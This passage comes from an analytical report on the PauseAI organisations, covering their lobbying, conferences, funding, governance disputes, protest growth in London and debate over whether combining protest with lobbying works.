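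The attendee came away encouraged but found the meetings hard to judge, since congressional staff are polite to everyone. Staff asked when superhuman AI might arrive and whether PauseAI worked with AI companies. One meeting gave New Jersey volunteers a potential lead on at least two more offices. Representative Veronica Escobar was supposed to attend another meeting, but a vote delayed her and she could only say hello. The attendee did not report any office agreeing to support a treaty.

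On 13 April, between the meetings, PauseAI US held a rally outside the Capitol. De Simone said close to 100 people attended. The attendee said few passers-by seemed to notice, but thought the rally had strengthened the volunteers' sense of belonging to a movement. That could matter as much as publicity, because local groups easily disappear when people lose interest.

### London again, September 2026

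The next PauseCon returned to training organisers. In *PauseCon London ’26*, PauseAI asked for people willing to "commit real time as volunteers" and then build groups or run campaigns at home. The weekend of 5 and 6 September included workshops on explaining catastrophic risk, keeping local groups going and working with other organisations. Volunteers also practised what they had learned by canvassing. On the Monday they could attend a panel with British politicians who had worked on AI legislation.

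The conference was free, with accommodation for up to 70 people. PauseAI's *PauseCon London 2026* gives attendance as 107, but the equivalent event-page figure in 2025 was far above the organisers' estimates. If the 2026 figure was too high by a similar proportion, between 55 and 70 people came.

### Who ran PauseAI Global, and who paid?

PauseAI Global's first full-time employee was Ella Hughes, an organising director who had previously worked with unions. She left at the end of 2025. After the Future of Life Institute grant in September 2025, PauseAI Global advertised paid positions for a policy director, a community manager and one leader each for the British and French groups. In mid-2026, it still listed a policy director among the people it would hire if it had more money.

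PauseAI US raised its money separately. In November 2024 it had three staff: Elmore, De Simone and Lee Green, its director of operations. One donor gave it $90,000 in response to that month's appeal. The Future of Life Institute also supported it, and in May 2026 published a recommended grant of $200,000 to raise public awareness and build community engagement.

Fournes took over as chief executive of PauseAI Global in December 2025. He had worked in deep learning for about ten years, then spent two years as a full-time, unpaid volunteer, mostly building PauseAI France. Before then, about twenty people shared the leadership, and different members came to different meetings. Fournes and a small paid team now make the decisions, with advice from senior volunteers and national leaders. They moved the organisation's work from Discord to a shared database under the rule "if it is not written down,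 it does not exist".

PauseAI Global then adopted a federation charter, under which national groups agree to common values, public positions, messaging guidelines and a code of conduct. Groups can add to these but not contradict them, and otherwise they decide almost everything for themselves. PauseAI Global can revoke a group's licence to use the PauseAI name. It also wants to be able to withdraw website domains and social media accounts, but had not finished setting this up by mid-2026. Until it does, a group that loses its licence could keep the accounts it uses to reach supporters.

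The charter is meant to keep fifteen or more groups to one message, but its central demand is inconsistent with the public statement. In the charter, PauseAI Global calls for a pause "until binding international safety standards are in place", leaving out the statement's two conditions, safety and democratic control. Governments could agree on binding standards long before anyone knew how to control a superintelligence, so the charter's condition could be much easier to meet.

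The new structure also made national groups responsible for raising their own money. PauseAI France could support itself, and PauseAI Australia said it could carry on without central funding. PauseAI UK, however, said in an appeal for core funding that it had only around three months of money left, even at its lowest level of spending.

PauseAI Global was also short of money. In mid-2026 it said it had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and would run out of funds in October. Its "survival" budget was $300,000 a year, enough to keep its executive team and hold two PauseCons annually, but more than its average spending of under $200,000 a year. For about $1 million it could fill the missing posts and develop groups in Asia, and for $3.5 million it could also run paid campaigns.

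A reader asked how PauseAI Global was telling local organisers that the central team might disappear. PauseAI Global replied that it was being open with them but did not want to worry them unnecessarily. It had also just heard of a large donation that should fund it for another two months, until about December. If the money ran out, it would go back to relying on volunteers. The September conference went ahead, but it is unclear whether PauseAI Global has since raised enough to continue into 2027.

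### The argument over leaving out PauseAI US

PauseAI Global's mid-2026 fundraising appeal covered its history in detail but mentioned PauseAI US only as a separate organisation with different leaders and methods. One commenter objected that nobody could properly evaluate PauseAI Global without knowing how the two had developed together, and called for "greater candor and proactive disclosure" while PauseAI Global was asking for donations.

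A member of PauseAI Global's staff replied that the appeal was already very long and that adding PauseAI US would confuse readers who didn't realise there were two organisations. She wrote that the shared history was not central to an overview of PauseAI Global, but that the group intended to say more about it. The commenter thought this sounded like customer service and doubted they would get a real answer. The staff member later left the question to Fournes, who knew the history better and was on leave.

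The commenter said Elmore had repeatedly attacked him and others on social media, and that both organisations had refused his requests to oppose these attacks. Another reader looked through her posts and found much in them appealing. An employee of PauseAI US defended her criticism of people who work for AI companies, and said the organisation's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional offices in their home districts.

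The objection about disclosure was fair. In a history on its website, PauseAI describes growing into "a network with national organizations like PauseAI US". The September 2025 newsletter had also cited American volunteers' calls to senators when announcing the Future of Life Institute grant. PauseAI Global could reasonably leave Elmore's conduct out of a funding appeal, but because it had used PauseAI US as evidence of its growth, it should have briefly explained to donors how the two were connected.

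PauseAI US operated independently of the federation, so the federation's rules provided no obvious way to resolve the dispute. In the discussion of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one commenter suggested that a funder try to make a deal with Elmore to give the "PauseAI US" name to the international organisation.

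## Did lobbying replace protest, and is the combined approach sound?

Lobbying did not replace protest. PauseAI US stopped listing protest as one of its main areas of work between 2024 and 2026, but it kept protesting. In London, the protests grew much larger while PauseAI UK built up its work with MPs.

### What the strategy documents list

In its November 2024 fundraising appeal, PauseAI US listed protesting and lobbying as its two major areas of work and called protests the core of its in-person organising. By May 2026, it listed media, volunteer-led local groups and grassroots lobbying as its three areas. It included protests under media, as one of several places where the group talks about a pause.

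This looks like a demotion for protests, but the group categorises its work loosely. Another fundraising text on the same donation page lists "two main fronts", building a movement and lobbying. The group's plans are a better guide. For the first half of 2025 it planned one protest a quarter, at least two lobbying events, and flyering and a social event every month. Protests were therefore already a small part of its calendar when it still listed them first.

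The budget doesn't show a shift either. PauseAI US expected to spend about $300,000 a year, including $260,000 on salaries and at most $15,000 on specific events. The group did not say how staff divided their time between protest and lobbying.

The purpose also stayed the same. PauseAI US wants to move the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians are willing to discuss seriously. It expects most of its benefit to come from making moderate safety measures easier to pass, even if governments never agree on a treaty. It saw protests as a way to change public opinion, and lobbying as a way to show politicians that a pause is possible.

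PauseAI Global's written strategy changed even less. It listed both protest and lobbying in 2024, and the May 2026 version of PauseAI's *Theory of Change* lists four methods: growing the movement, protests, lobbying and informing the public. Two undated drafts list the same methods in the same order, and the passages on protest and lobbying are identical in all three versions.

The section on treaties did change, giving more prominence to both politicians and the public. In what appears to be the earliest draft, PauseAI only described how a few countries usually start a treaty and others join. In a fuller draft, it added that it needed to convince politicians to begin negotiations. By May 2026, it had added that this would require public awareness and support.

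Identical wording may also mean that nobody revised the page. In May 2026 PauseAI still wrote that even small protests can get "very good media coverage", although Meindertsma had said two years earlier that journalists were ignoring the later protests.

Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, believes that protests were the most visible part of the group's work but only a small portion of it, and that most of the results came from "invisible volunteer lobbying". He gave no breakdown of hours or results, so this is his impression. If he is right, outsiders partly mistook protest for PauseAI's main activity, and some of the apparent shift only reflects lobbying becoming more visible.

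### The protests in London grew

Before mid-2025, PauseAI UK's largest protest had fewer than 50 people. Michaël Trazzi, the documentary maker, said about 75 people attended the Google DeepMind protest in June 2025.

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people on a march from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. The marchers demanded that the companies' chief executives publicly support a pause. PauseAI UK shared the march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms AI already causes. Pull the Plug estimated turnout at 500. PauseAI UK wrote that the two groups were equally represented, so closer to 150 people may have come for a pause. Miller thought this figure slightly too low, because many people supported both groups.

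*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) then reported in September that tens of thousands of people had signed up within days, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings about extinction. One warning came from an Anthropic researcher, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street, the prime minister's office, that month.

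It returned on 21 November with a march from the BBC's headquarters. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported a turnout of around 1,000 and wrote that PauseAI had called the march its largest rally. The Caracas newspaper report *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* also put the crowd close to a thousand. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, reported only "hundreds", so a thousand is best treated as the upper estimate.

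Two weeks later, Pull the Plug marched to Downing Street with the environmental group Extinction Rebellion instead. LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) put that crowd in the hundreds too.

The targets also changed. The marchers addressed company bosses in February but went to the prime minister's door in September and November, so PauseAI UK was now aiming its protests and lobbying at the same people.

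### Why do both?

Meindertsma argues that protest and lobbying help each other. Protests attract attention and bring in volunteers, some of whom go on to lobby. They also make the group recognisable, which helps it get meetings because politicians can see that it represents more people than those in the room. Lobbyists can then give politicians information that can't be conveyed on a placard. He points out that Greenpeace has worked this way for decades.

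PauseAI's own account of the problem gives another reason. In its passage on lobbying, PauseAI says the core issue is that politicians lack information and emotional insight. Elsewhere in the same document, it says that politicians who understood the risks might still refuse to slow AI down, because their country would lose money and strategic power. If so, a well-informed volunteer can convince a politician of the risks and still not get them to act. The politician also needs a reason to accept those losses, and voters can provide one.

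Saskia Bricmont, the member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI in Brussels, called for more public support, which fits the theory well. But this is only one case, and such a call can also be a polite way for a sympathetic politician to avoid promising anything.

The support also has to come from MPs' own constituents. An MP for a town in the north of England has little reason to worry about a protest in London unless some of the protesters live in that town. PauseAI UK therefore gives local groups three jobs: to deliver a standard talk on AI risk, to bring as many members as possible to meet their MP, and to advertise protests and arrange transport to them. The same people can then protest in London and lobby their MP as constituents.

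PauseAI UK takes the American sugar lobby as its model. It quotes a politician who got calls for five weeks from people who made pumps, plugs or boxes for sugar producers and thought their jobs were at risk. PauseAI UK's version would have 10,000 volunteers nationally, with 20 in each MP's constituency, but covering all 650 constituencies at that rate would take 13,000.

PauseAI UK, with about 20 regular organisers, is also far from 10,000. Miller estimated that, with its current staff and funding, the group had a 20% chance of reaching that number before AI transforms society, and about a 50% chance with ten staff. Even these estimates count anyone who gives five hours a month, including time at events. Unlike PauseAI's volunteers, the sugar callers were defending their own wages and had employers who could tell them when to call.

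PauseAI Global calls itself a "Change Agent". The term is best known from the American activist Bill Moyer, who divided the work of social movements into four roles. Citizens show that the movement shares ordinary people's values, rebels protest and disrupt, reformers take demands to parliaments and courts, and change agents organise the wider public to take part. PauseAI also does some of the work of rebels and reformers, but the label fits its training and local groups well. A change agent succeeds only if large numbers of people join in, which is a demanding standard.

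### What independent research suggests

Academic studies offer some support for each method separately. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole tested constituent lobbying in *Call Your Legislator* (2015) by randomly choosing which Michigan state legislators would receive calls from constituents in favour of an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

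This is strong evidence that calls can change votes, because they were randomly assigned. But it comes from one bill in one state, and opposing bullying carries little political risk. The result applies best to campaigns like the one for SB 1047, where state legislators had a bill to vote on. It is less relevant to a treaty that would require a government to restrain some of its country's most valuable companies.

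*Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues, used rainfall to study the effect of protests. The conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009, and rain kept people at home in some places. The rain had nothing to do with local politics, so comparing rainy and dry places that had been equally likely to get rain could separate the effect of a large rally from the effect of already having many conservatives nearby.

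Where the weather was good, the movement was stronger afterwards, Republicans won more votes in 2010, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester led to well over one additional Republican vote.

The Tea Party protests' effect on the movement's later strength supports PauseAI's claim that protests recruit. Their effect on votes is harder to apply to PauseAI. The Tea Party brought out hundreds of thousands of people in one day, and they had a major party to vote for the following year. PauseAI UK had at most about a thousand people in one city and supports no party. Neither study tested whether a group that both protests and lobbies does better than one that uses a single method.

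### Could a million people march?

PauseAI UK has imagined a scenario in which protest succeeds. In it, the group's protests double in size every seven months as AI improves. Then an AI catastrophe, serious but not fatal to humanity, alarms the public. A million people march in Westminster, and the prime minister commits to opening negotiations on a global pause.

Trazzi first questioned the doubling, pointing out that PauseAI UK had compared sign-ups for PauseAI alone with a February crowd that included Pull the Plug's supporters. He estimated that the number of people who came specifically for a pause was 20, 20, 40 and then 150 over about two and a half years. That is a doubling roughly every ten months, with most of the growth at the end. His series is also rough, because the figure of 40 seems inconsistent with his own estimate of 75 outside DeepMind.

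Miller replied that the criticisms were "basically valid" and that he hadn't meant seven months as an exact figure. He said one protest, in February 2025, was unusually small because he had been busy and had put much less work into it. He added that turnout always depends heavily on the work that goes into organising. This is a good argument for paying organisers, but it weakens PauseAI UK's claim that AI progress will be the main cause of its growth.

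If attendance had doubled every seven months from 300 in February, the November march, held after this exchange, would have drawn about 720 people. A crowd of 1,000 would be well above that, but Anadolu Ajansı's "hundreds" could mean more or fewer. The growth was not steady, however. Miller told Foot that everything had "completely changed" in a single week in September. This supports his view that alarming news brings people in, but it doesn't support predicting the size of a protest from a smooth curve.

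Trazzi then estimated how likely the million-person scenario was. Even if the doubling continued until early 2029, the protests would reach only about 10,000 people, so the catastrophe would have to make them a hundred times larger. He multiplied three rough probabilities:

- He gave a 50% chance that the doubling would continue.
- He gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would increase turnout enough.
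- He gave a 10% chance that the government would act because of the protest.

The result is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

Miller objected that the last two factors are not independent, because a catastrophe big enough to bring a million people onto the streets would also make the government much more likely to act. He called the chance of government action in that case "fairly high" without giving a number, and raised the estimated chance of such a catastrophe to 30%.

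Miller is right that the events are dependent, but their probabilities can still be multiplied as long as each one assumes that the earlier events have happened. A 10% chance of government action after a catastrophe and a march of a million people does seem low. If "fairly high" means 50%, the total becomes 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5%, which is fifteen times Trazzi's figure.

The estimate is most sensitive to the hundredfold jump in turnout, which the events of September tested on a small scale. Hacking by AI agents and a widely reported extinction warning brought in tens of thousands of sign-ups, but the march two months later was about three times the size of February's. A real catastrophe would presumably have a much greater effect. Still, far fewer people marched than signed up, and the scenario depends on closing that gap.

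Even if the chance were 7.5%, that figure would not measure PauseAI UK's own contribution. Trazzi noted that a million people might march after a catastrophe whether or not PauseAI existed, and that Britain might have little influence over a treaty that mainly constrains the United States and China. Miller thought donors should ask how much larger the protests would be if they funded PauseAI UK. He cited London's record of hosting the biggest AI protests as evidence that the group makes a difference, but admitted there were "a million confounders". London also has Google DeepMind and hundreds of AI safety researchers, which could help explain the size of its protests.

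### Polarisation, inexperience and violence

One reader of the PauseAI US appeal worried that public campaigning would turn AI safety into a partisan issue. PauseAI US describes itself as bipartisan, and De Simone has met offices from both parties. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders were on the same side in the fight over preemption, which suggests that the issue had not yet split along party lines. PauseAI UK tries to avoid polarisation by campaigning on a single issue in politically neutral language.

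Marching with other groups makes it harder for PauseAI to stay politically neutral. One commenter complained that an AI protest had felt like a generic left-wing event against big technology companies. A chant telling chief executives and "techbros" to get "back in the basement" started a long debate within PauseAI. At the February march, Maxime Fournes presented the mix of groups as a strength. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that he told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything", and argued that people with such different concerns deserved a hearing when they all wanted AI to slow down. But campaigners on labour, art and ethics can have different concerns and still vote for the same parties, so the coalition may not look broad to a conservative.

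Another potential donor was confident that PauseAI US could run protests but less sure about its lobbying. Elmore replied that her group's authority came from its grassroots support, not from prestige or money. The Michigan experiment supports her, because constituents without any expertise changed votes there. Such constituents are less useful when an aide asks how inspectors would verify a treaty. PauseAI UK partly deals with this by leaving detailed treaty drafts to specialists such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

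Elmore also cited the radical flank effect, in which a group with bold demands makes more moderate groups seem reasonable. A request for outside testing of AI models may sound modest to a politician who has just heard a request to stop building them. Bold demands can also hurt moderate groups if politicians start to see everyone who worries about AI as extreme.

That danger became more serious in April 2026, when someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. PauseAI UK states an "absolute commitment to non-violence" and deliberately uses a more measured tone than most campaign groups. But PauseAI Global's code of conduct does not bind PauseAI US, and PauseAI Global has little control over people who join its Discord server. A congressional aide may not be able to tell these organisations apart, or distinguish them from Stop AI, so polite volunteers could lose meetings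 because of a stranger's actions.
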